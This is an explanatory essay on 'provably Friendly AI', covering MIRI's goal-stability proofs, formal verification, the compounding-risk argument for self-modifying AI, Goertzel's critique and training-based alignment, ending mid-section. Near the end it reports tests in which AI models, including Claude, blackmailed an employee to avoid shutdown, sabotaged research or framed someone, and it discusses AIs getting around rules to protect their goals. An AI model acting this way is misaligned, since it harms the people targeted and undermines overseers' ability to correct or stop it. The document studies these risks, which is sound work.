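# Provably Friendly AI: whether it is feasible, and the weaker substitutes proposed for it

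## What a proof of friendliness would have to show

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. He did most of his work on it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, including designing AI. Such a machine could rewrite its own code or build a successor, which could do the same, and the last version might be far more capable than the people who built the first. Those people would therefore want some reason to think that the last version will still pursue the original goals, and that those goals were worth pursuing. The institute hoped that mathematical proof could supply part of that reason.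 Critics called the hoped-for result "provably Friendly AI", and much of the dispute since then has been about what such a proof would show.

### The early texts

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covers any system advanced enough to make real-world plans, however much further it develops. He divided the work into three problems: building an AI that gets a given decision right (content), one that can learn to get decisions right (acquisition), and one that wants to learn (structure). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, he argued, but a well-structured AI could correct them.

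He also told designers to plan for a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence within weeks or hours, too fast for people to intervene. He called this assumption "conservative" in the sense that a bridge engineer is conservative when planning for ten times the expected traffic, though he also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. Under this assumption, the first version must contain no unrecoverable error, and no safety measure may depend on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed.

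Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, put the problem in more mathematical terms. Friendly AI, he wrote, requires three things:

1. Keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant" fixed in a goal system that modifies itself. The goal system is the part of an AI that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about; an invariant is a property that stays true through every step of a process.
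2. Choosing something nice to do with the AI.
3. Designing a framework for the invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

He called the last of these the hard part and ranked choosing something nice midway in difficulty. He described keeping the invariant fixed as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but MIRI's mathematicians later ran into trouble with it. By Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on proof cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system.

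Yudkowsky already held in 2004 that an AI's goals could be proven perfectly stable and still lead to human extinction. He illustrated the hard part with goals of this kind. An AI whose invariant is a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. The same page lists ways to wipe out humanity. One is to have a theory of intelligence good enough for deductive, goal-preserving self-improvement, used by people who cannot choose an invariant that does what they think it does.

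He proposed that the nice thing for the AI to do was to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and to act where those extrapolated wishes agree. He offered this as a starting procedure that could write its own replacement, not as a moral code, and added that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005.

### A thermostat with a proof

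In 2001, Yudkowsky used a thermostat as his first example of a goal-seeking device. A small thermostat program is enough to show what a proof about a program consists of.

Suppose the program reads the room temperature once a minute. If the reading is 21°C or less, it switches the heater on for the next minute; otherwise it switches the heater off. The specification, a precise statement of the property to prove, is that the room never gets warmer than 22°C. The proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the room. Two assumptions are enough here: the room warms by at most one degree in a minute with the heater on, and it does not warm at all with the heater off.

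Let $T_n$ be the temperature at the $n$-th reading, and suppose $T_n \le 22$. If $T_n \le 21$, the heater may run, and $T_{n+1} \le T_n + 1 \le 22$. If $T_n$ is between 21 and 22, the heater is off, so $T_{n+1} \le T_n \le 22$. In both cases the next reading is within the limit, and so is the temperature between the two readings. A room that starts at or below 22 degrees therefore never exceeds 22 degrees, which no amount of testing could have established.

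Engineers call it formal verification when a computer checks every step of such an argument against the program. A typical property that can be proved, according to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that a controller never runs two motors at once in opposite directions. Much larger proofs exist. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who became a persistent critic of the institute's programme, called formal verification a seeming prerequisite to safe AGI in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs* (2005), since otherwise a bug might keep a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly.

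The thermostat's guarantee depends on several unproved assumptions. The sensor must read correctly, the switch must work, the compiler must translate the program faithfully (a gap that CompCert narrows), and the chip must execute it correctly. The proof also assumes that a room does not warm up while its heater is off, which is false on a hot day. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2001, writing that enough heat will push the room past the target, although the thermostat will still steer it closer to the target than it would otherwise be. The proof is still valid in that case, but its assumption about the room is false.

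A specification can also leave out something people want. If it only requires a thermostat to keep the room below 22 degrees, one that never switches the heater on meets it, and the proof is shorter. The pipes can still freeze, because the specification sets no minimum temperature.

World models are harder to write when a program interacts with anything complicated. *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* contrasts the two motors with a proof that a program never triggers a bug in the database software it talks to, through some series of innocent-looking requests. That proof would need a model of someone else's code, including its unknown bugs. Hardware can also behave unexpectedly. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One solution ignored the board's capacitors,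 used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulated board with only the features its designers thought relevant would never have shown this.

### Which claim MIRI hoped to prove

Someone who wants to rely on a thermostat that can rewrite its own program might ask for a proof of any of three claims. The first is that the specification captures what is good, so that a room kept to it is what the occupants need. The second is that the goal survives each rewrite, so that every later version still keeps the heater off above 21 degrees. The third is that the actual room, with its windows and its weather, stays comfortable. A proof of any one of these claims does not establish the other two.

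MIRI hoped to prove that an AI's goal survives self-improvement. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a January mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness in the technical sense as an invariant that one can prove a self-improving optimizer obeys. He noted that this leaves open whether anyone has picked the right invariant. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. If someone built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximize its "reward channel", the machine might still come to treat a counter in its own memory as that channel, instead of the green button its programmers press. The formal definition would still fit and the theorem would still hold, but Yudkowsky wrote that "you would have proved something unhelpful".

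The message ends with four problems: find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible, build an optimizer that proves it follows a given invariant, find a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and "intend something good". Proof in the ordinary sense could settle only the first two. For the third, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check the invariant against its programmers' intentions, though he was still trying to work out how. He suggested a confidence of perhaps 90 percent in the translation, compared with near-certainty about the behaviour of the transistors.

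Yudkowsky explained what he meant most clearly in a later comment, which Goertzel quoted in several blog posts from March 2010, including *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). The proof, Yudkowsky wrote, "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It concerns only what happens inside the processor. One can state the property he described as follows. An AI $A$ has property $P$ if it tries to maximize a goal function $U$ given its own beliefs, and if it replaces itself with a new version $A'$ only when $A'$ also has $P$. If the first version has $P$, so does every later version. The definition refers to itself on purpose, because each version must preserve the commitment to preserve the goal as well as the goal itself. But $U$ could be any goal function, even one that counts smiley faces, and $P$ doesn't require the AI's beliefs to be true.

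The institute gave this answer consistently. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008) applies the guarantee to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, and requires the guarantee to hold through a billion successive self-modifications. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compares the case with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but inspection might well show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones.

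They drew the line there because a chip is almost perfectly deterministic and the outside world is not, so strong guarantees are at least conceivable for what happens on the chip. Also, an AI whose tactic fails in the world can update its beliefs and try again, but after a catastrophic change to its own goals, it may not want to undo the change.

Goertzel named the two notions "internally" and "physically" Friendly AI, and thought the internal kind was interesting mainly as a stepping stone. In his deliberately silly example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, so an AI that smart would doom everyone even with a perfect internal proof. He also suspected that goal preservation was probably not that hard to prove if parts of the AI's architecture stay fixed. Yudkowsky had said something close to this in 2004. Goertzel's worry was the link between the internal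 property and the physical world, which the institute never said its proof would supply.

Others want a proof about results in the world, though only for a short list of them. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked for systems in which certain harms, such as the theft of nuclear launch codes or a designer pandemic, are impossible according to the laws of physics.

### The phrase "provably Friendly"

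In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wrote, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, that staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because readers often took them as a promise of certainty. No proof could give that, because the formal specification might not capture everything people care about and the proof might contain an error. Cryptographers had met both problems in systems they called "provably secure". He also did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, and thought that perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough.

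Muehlhauser added that he could find no case of Yudkowsky using the phrase. In October 2014 he appended some similar phrases that a reader had sent him. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining it, and of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" as part of the only route he could see to a Friendly AI. So the association had some basis in Yudkowsky's own writing, even if critics made it stronger. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, wrote of a "provably Friendly architecture". *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* went further, describing the institute as holding out for "100% safety", though it conceded that such safety does not exist.

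Yudkowsky best explained what he wanted from proof in a mailing-list message of September 2005, which MIRI reprinted in the same addition. He wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He accepted that a proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. An AI that rewrites itself many times needs a very long series of judgements, and if each is merely probable, the chance of an error grows with the length of the series. The claim about long proofs depends on mechanical checking, because mathematicians make more mistakes in long proofs written by hand than in short ones. Yudkowsky's model was processor verification, in which people choose lemmas to help a machine verify the design.

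Muehlhauser summarized the position as "If we prove it correct, it might work," and added that without a proof it definitely would not. Critics have mostly attacked the second, stronger claim. Yudkowsky no longer talks this way. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment (alignment is the newer word for getting an AI to pursue the intended goals). He would accept a powerful AGI, built by any method, that had a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think anyone was on course to build one.

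Researchers have taken four positions on these questions, two of them Goertzel's. MIRI held for years that only a design with a proof of goal stability has a real chance of being safe, however hard the proof may be. Goertzel would build AGI without a guarantee and learn to steer it by studying early systems. His other proposal is to first build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI that would guard humanity for a limited time while people deliberate, and then hand over control. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose proving narrower properties. They would set precise limits on what an AI may do and require even an untrusted AI to supply proofs that cheap, reliable hardware can check.

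## The case that only a proven design is safe enough

Yudkowsky's main argument for proof is about small risks that repeat. An AI that improves itself makes many changes to its own code, and any one of them might damage its goals. Suppose each change does so with probability $p$, however well the earlier ones went. The goals then survive one change with probability $1-p$, and $n$ changes with probability

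$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the goals have about a 37% chance of lasting through a million changes. Over a billion changes, the chance is $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. To keep the total risk to 1% over a billion changes, $p$ would have to be about $10^{-11}$, or one in a hundred billion.

| Chance of damage per change | Goals survive 50 changes | Goals survive a million | Goals survive a billion |
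|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | 37% | about 0 |
| 1 in 100 billion | almost 100% | 99.999% | 99% |

The large numbers come from the institute. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 of a million code changes in a row, and Yudkowsky elsewhere wrote of a billion. He explained the reasoning most carefully in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a June 2013 post introducing a draft paper on his work with Marcello Herreshoff. He wrote that the point of using something like proof was to avoid a "conditionally independent component" of risk in each self-modification, meaning a new chance of disaster at every step even if all the earlier steps went well.

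Testing can't show that $p$ is as low as $10^{-11}$. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the changes the AI will really make. Yudkowsky gave evolutionary algorithms as an example of an unsuitable method. They keep a change if it raises the average score on a set of test problems, and the average can rise even when the change damages the code that represents the goals.

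With machine-checked proofs, the risk lies in the axioms and does not grow with the number of proofs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some axiom is false. An AI that accepts only changes it can prove safe from those axioms runs a total risk of at most about 5%, whether it makes ten changes or a billion. Its builders can also look for any false axiom before the AI makes its first change.

### The analogy with computer chips

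Yudkowsky (2006) again used processor verification as a model in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in an Oxford University Press book in 2008. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so its engineers prove the design correct first.

In 2006, neither people nor software alone could find and check a proof with ten billion steps. A theorem-proving program has to search through an exponentially growing number of possible steps. Human mathematicians can prove much harder theorems than a program can, but they could not check that many steps. So an engineer guides the program from one lemma (an intermediate result) to the next, and a simple checker verifies the formal proof.

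Yudkowsky suggested that an AI rewriting itself might both invent large designs as people do and check them as reliably as a machine. He offered this as one way for an AI to stay knowably stable, but did not work it out in the chapter. Some people thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its code. He replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to want to, and that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. An AI could still change its goals by mistake, and he wanted verification to prevent that.

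A failure rate like $10^{-11}$ is plausible on a chip. Circuits hold each bit in one of two sharply separated states, so small disturbances do not build up. Redundancy lowers the rate further. If three copies of a value each go wrong independently with a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a trillion. Yudkowsky claimed this reliability only for the AI's changes to itself, and in 2013 he narrowed the claim further, writing that something like mathematical reasoning "may be appropriate" for certain types of self-modification during some stages of development.

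The analogy is weak in other respects. Chip designers know exactly what multiplication is, and they verify one finished design. A self-improving AI would have to verify every successor, including some that work in ways its first programmers never thought of, against a goal that nobody has yet written down. The method also suits only designs that people can understand. Yudkowsky noted in the same chapter that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, and that chip engineers avoid this problem by choosing designs they understand. He compared some early researchers' faith in neural networks to alchemy.

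### When the risks stop adding up

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that errors are independent and that their rate never falls. A reader who discussed the argument with Yudkowsky in 2013 imagined a risk of 1% for the first change, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on. The total risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks:

$$0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + \dots = 0.0111\dots$$

The goals therefore have almost a 99% chance of surviving any number of changes. Even a much slower fall in risk makes a large difference. If the $k$-th change carries a risk of $0.01/k$, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the goals eventually fail, but the chance that they fail within a billion changes is only about 19%.

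It's unclear whether the rate would fall. An AI with the right goals has a reason to protect them and should get better at checking its work as it becomes more capable, but its later changes may be larger and harder to check. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know in advance how quickly the risk would drop.

In Yudkowsky's own account of what would happen by default, the risk from each change falls over time. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an AI built by researchers with shallow insights. It improves itself haphazardly for a while, and its values may drift. Then it becomes smart enough to guarantee its own improvements, and whatever values it has by that time stay fixed forever. Nearly all the danger comes before the guarantee. Even a thousand haphazard changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the AI's goals, would leave those goals only a 37% chance of survival.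 An AI that learns to guarantee its changes later can't undo this damage and will probably see no reason to, so on Yudkowsky's view the guarantee has to cover the AI's changes from the start.

Errors can also share a cause, as when many proofs rest on one false axiom. Another participant in the 2013 discussion thought that methods other than logic could produce the same effect, and suggested martingales, a tool from probability theory. In one version, the AI has a safety score between 0 (irreversible catastrophe) and 1, and only changes that do not lower the expected score are allowed. Because the score can't exceed 1, its expected value can't exceed the chance that it is still above 0. An AI that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 0. The mathematics is sound, but the discussion produced no workable idea of what the score would measure. Yudkowsky asked where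 the underlying guarantees would come from, since test results are weaker evidence once the AI meets conditions unlike those of the tests.

The formula also treats every error as permanent. Suppose people catch and reverse 99 out of every 100 damaging changes, which divides $p$ by 100. Over 50 changes with an original risk of 1% each, this supervision reduces the total risk from 39% to about 0.5%. Over a billion changes with an original risk of one in a million each, the goals still almost certainly fail.

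### The 2013 exchange over "40% safety"

In 2013, Yudkowsky defended the argument in the comments on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post that challenged it on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded. The post argued that the institute should put some of its effort into "heuristic" safety, meaning measures that make an AI safer without proving anything. It claimed that a 40% chance of 40% safety is better than a 10% chance of full safety, because $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$.

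Yudkowsky said his position had been strawmanned and rejected the 40% figure. He replied that over a billion self-modifications, any independent chance of damaging the goals each time adds up to near certainty. He argued that people who are content with a plan that seems 40% likely to work will never examine it closely enough to find that its real chance is about zero, and that only someone with a higher standard would. He added that his own method was not 100% safe either. He considered certain precautions necessary because he had not yet thought of a way to do without them.

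His correction to zero reverses the comparison, but any figure below 25% in place of "40% safety" would also make the 10% chance of full safety the better bet. However, the 10% is also a guess, and it has to account for the chance that a small institute finishes its theory before someone else builds an AGI. The failure to think of an alternative also doesn't show that none exists.

A commenter gave some support to his claim about standards, having worked as a research assistant in cryptography, a field where people often overrate the security of their designs. The commenter recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. That is a good reason to distrust loose arguments for safety, though it also counts against proofs that no machine has checked.

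Others in the thread wanted several safeguards at once, such as triggers that stop the AI when it enters dangerous territory. If two safeguards fail independently, each 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time. A sceptic replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeats them all, so the failures would not be independent. Yudkowsky accepted triggers as a fallback that might reveal an unsafe design early enough for people to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to patch the fault and carry on.

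The most important reply was about the speed of takeoff. As one commenter pointed out, the post had already granted that heuristic measures are useless if the first AGI soon goes through a hard takeoff, so the dispute was over whether it would. In a slow takeoff, some people might keep powerful but not yet superintelligent systems from killing everyone while others finished an AI that would stay Friendly. Another commenter doubted that an AI made of many loosely connected heuristics would pursue goals consistently enough for the usual arguments about a hard takeoff to apply.

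### How much depends on a hard takeoff

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky wrote during the debate that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. A billion changes come to about 1,650 a second over a week, or about 16 a second over two years. Nobody could review each one at either speed, so the argument from accumulating errors works about as well for two years as for a week.

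But the slower takeoff gives people other chances to act. The economist Robin Hanson observed that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends both on a large number of changes and on their coming from one AI or one project that nobody outside can stop. Goertzel also included a hard takeoff among the premises when he reconstructed the institute's case. If people can halt the process every few hundred changes, examine the result and go back to an earlier version, they can tolerate a much higher $p$.

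### AI development in 2025 and 2026

One reader of the 2013 draft objected that its self-modifying agent was only one of a vast number of possible models of AI, so work on it would probably never apply to anything. The reader noted that the Chinese economy is also a self-improving system of a sort. AI has since developed in a way that the draft's model does not describe well. Companies train a model, test it, release it and train the next one, with growing help from their existing models.

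Willison (2026), who collects the companies' statements about this on his weblog, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention. Moving to a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Anthropic also expects Claude to discover "compute multipliers" by itself, which are improvements that let the company train an equally capable model with less computing power.

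Even so, people decide when to train each new model, and the number of generations is in the dozens. Over 50 generations, a risk of 1 in 5,000 per generation would keep the total to 1%. That is far less demanding than $10^{-11}$, though nobody knows how to measure the risk for a single generation. If it were 1%, the total over 50 generations would be 39%.

The formula also assumes that the AI carries its goals from one version to the next, so that any damage to them passes to all later versions. But a company can in principle discard a flawed model and start again from its own intentions. This safeguard weakens as models write more of the training code and do more of the testing, because a flaw might then pass unnoticed to the next generation. The adjustments to a network's parameters during training are a poor match for the changes the formula counts, even though a single training run makes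 a very large number of them. The AI does not choose these adjustments, and they are not independent, because one training procedure produces them all.

Research on AI agents offers some evidence about whether failure rates stay constant, although it concerns failed tasks, not damaged goals. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works. As *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* summarizes his model, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. The post instead adopts a model in which the risk declines as an agent works, and every fresh agent starts at the high initial rate. If newly trained models behaved like fresh agents, the risk to their goals would not keep falling from one generation to the next.

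An AI might also decline to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this depends on the order in which AIs acquire three capabilities: improving themselves, recognizing the risk from a misaligned AI, and aligning an improved one. An AI that recognizes the risk before it can align an improved version has a reason not to improve itself, and Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. In terms of the formula, such an AI keeps $n$ at zero until it can make $p$ very small. At present this restraint would protect people very little, because a company can train a successor even if the current model would not.

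*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes a newer argument for extreme caution that does not depend on a long series of changes. It argues that some projects allow only one try, because a bad enough failure leaves no chance to try again. One example is Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander that could receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update to its battery software accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had relied on being able to send corrections, and this mistake left them unable to send any. A company that counts on retraining or shutting down a powerful AI runs a similar risk the first time it deploys one.

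This argument supports great caution, but not proof in particular. According to the essay, space engineers do not expect mathematical guarantees for a probe, because conditions in space never quite match test conditions. They rely on well-understood physics and years of preparation, and they still lose probes. Someone who accepts that there is only one try might conclude that nobody should attempt it yet, and MIRI itself now calls for a halt.

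## The case for building and studying AI without a guarantee

Ben Goertzel agreed with the Singularity Institute that an AGI might wipe out humanity, but not that it probably would unless someone first proved the design safe. In October 2010 he named that stronger claim the institute's "Scary Idea" in a blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published. He wrote it after many people influenced by the Singularity Institute commented on his blog that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and he was for a time its Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

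### The four premises

Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he pieced one together from conversations and online material. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values is likely to drift quickly into something with little respect for them.
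3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is very likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he thought broad intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He was more doubtful about the rest. He wrote that human values are probably robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about how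 a takeoff would end, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that people would discover by experimenting with early systems.

His point about values is weak. Human values have changed a great deal, but always among people who share much of their biology. The premise concerns a powerful machine that gets some of those values wrong, and there is no historical example of that. His expectation of gradual progress has held up better so far. Companies have released a series of increasingly capable models, and researchers have been able to test each one.

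Doubting the premises also doesn't make AGI safe. Someone with no idea whether a hard takeoff will happen, or whether it would end badly, might put both chances at 50%. The chance of disaster by that route would then be 25%, which is far from "almost sure" but still an enormous risk. Goertzel gave several reasons for accepting some risk. People die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure. Nanotechnology and biotechnology are dangerous too, and he doubted that people could manage them without help. He also expected the race to build AGI to continue whatever he did. The argument from disease depends on how long a delay would last, since a delay would postpone the cures but extinction would rule them out.

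Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. Physicists may revise the laws it assumes, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design was the closest thing he knew of to a provably safe one, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

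### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel wanted to treat the ethics of AGI as an experimental science. Researchers would build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study how they behave and think. From the results they would try to develop a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an AI Nanny to guard against dangerous technologies.

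*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes what developers could do in the meantime. Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked together on OpenCog, thought it implausible that anyone could be certain how beings far more intelligent than people would behave, and looked for ways to make a Friendly outcome significantly more likely than not.

Some of their measures concern the AGI's upbringing. People learn ethics from remembered cases, empathy, explicit reasoning and habit, and Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to be able to learn in all these ways. They also wanted its teaching to suit its stage of development, so that it would learn to share with its peers before being taught about the nature of justice. In their own project, human players would teach OpenCog's characters inside a game world by rewarding or reproaching them for their choices and explaining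 why.

Goertzel and Pitt departed from the human model on goals. People drop their goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about what they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving an AGI a few explicit top goals, from which it would work out subgoals, and having these guide a large share of its activity. Tying each top goal to a network of related concepts should make it harder to dislodge. They admitted that other processes in the system might still cause it to act against its stated goals. Their own experiments had made little progress. OpenCog's characters had drives to keep up their energy, reduce their uncertainty and seek company, but these were not chosen to promote friendliness.

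They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. The AGI would therefore need a strong built-in desire to consult others before changing itself. They noted that this approach is almost the opposite of "boxing", which means confining an AI and limiting its contact with the world. Its weak point is that the AGI could lose this desire in one of its first changes, and would then stop consulting anyone about later ones. The institute wanted a proof to rule out this kind of change.

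Goertzel and Pitt also proposed building a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong. They conceded that if one member changed its ethics and quickly outgrew the others, the others would be powerless to stop it, although a large and uniform network might respond in time.

The AGIs' values would come from the public. Yudkowsky had proposed letting a program extrapolate humanity's wishes. Goertzel and Pitt preferred to have people work out shared values themselves, through long discussions with others who disagree with them, and hoped that new internet tools would make this possible on a large scale. They modeled these discussions on a method that had helped to end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail.

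Their last recommendation was to develop advanced AGI sooner. Hardware and programming tools keep improving, so developing the same ideas would take longer in 2012 than in 2022, which would give ethics researchers more time to keep up. They wrote that practical work was then in no danger of outpacing ethical theory. This argument for starting early gives much less support to speeding up AI development now that the tools are powerful.

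Goertzel and Pitt said that none of the nine measures was particularly well understood, and they thought it was impossible to estimate how much the measures would improve the odds, but they expected the combination to help. Several of the measures would fail together in a hard takeoff, because human teachers and public discussion would be too slow.

### The institute's replies

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, debated these questions with Goertzel in writing. The institute's supporters were telling Goertzel that his project would kill everyone. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute, but he made a substantial concession by acknowledging that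 nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

Goertzel objected in particular to the premise about random minds. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the institute had told his students at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. By his account, she argued that a random mind has practically no chance of being Friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and bring it into society. She then made the weaker claim that the risk was not zero and that people should be very careful.

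A reader of the dialogue offered a short argument that doesn't rely on claims about random minds. A hard takeoff would make an AI extremely powerful and fix its goals permanently. The results would be horrible unless those goals included everything that matters to people, and an AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values by itself. This argument assumes a hard takeoff and the fragility of values, both of which Goertzel doubted.

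Muehlhauser argued that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its final goals, and that some steps, such as protecting those goals from change, are useful for almost any goal. If programmers add rules forbidding such steps, a superhuman AGI will see that it could do better by getting around the rules. He concluded in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) that such an AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what people want, because what people want is complex and fragile, and they are confused about it.

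He drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought this theoretical possibility hardly mattered. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" that intelligence and goals are closely connected in practice. His example of a stupid goal was turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought an AGI that could revise its goals as it learned about the world would be very unlikely to end up with that one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but added that the institute had none for its view either.

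If Goertzel is right that a highly intelligent system's goals tend to drift, this is a problem for his own programme too. An AGI might drift away from the kindness its teachers taught it as easily as from an obsession with Mickey Mouse. He would need to show that it drifts towards goals that are good for people, because goals can be harmful without being "stupid".

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about where drives like self-protection would come from. Goertzel thought Bostrom's argument assumed something like natural selection among AIs, and he doubted that careful engineering would produce such drives. Muehlhauser thought the ability to plan was enough to produce them.

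Goertzel admitted that he was relying on intuition too. He strongly felt that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could only argue that this was plausible. He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That is about right as a description of politics, but it does not settle who should have to make their case first when a failed project could kill people who never agreed to it.

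### Alignment by training and testing

The leading AI companies now follow much of Goertzel's programme, though with a very different system. They train large language models on huge amounts of text, test how the models behave, look for the causes of bad behaviour and change the next model's training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has defended this approach in terms close to Goertzel's. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

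*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how such work goes. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in tests that used fictional scenarios. In one, an AI learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee.

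The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and retested them. The sizes below are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
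| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
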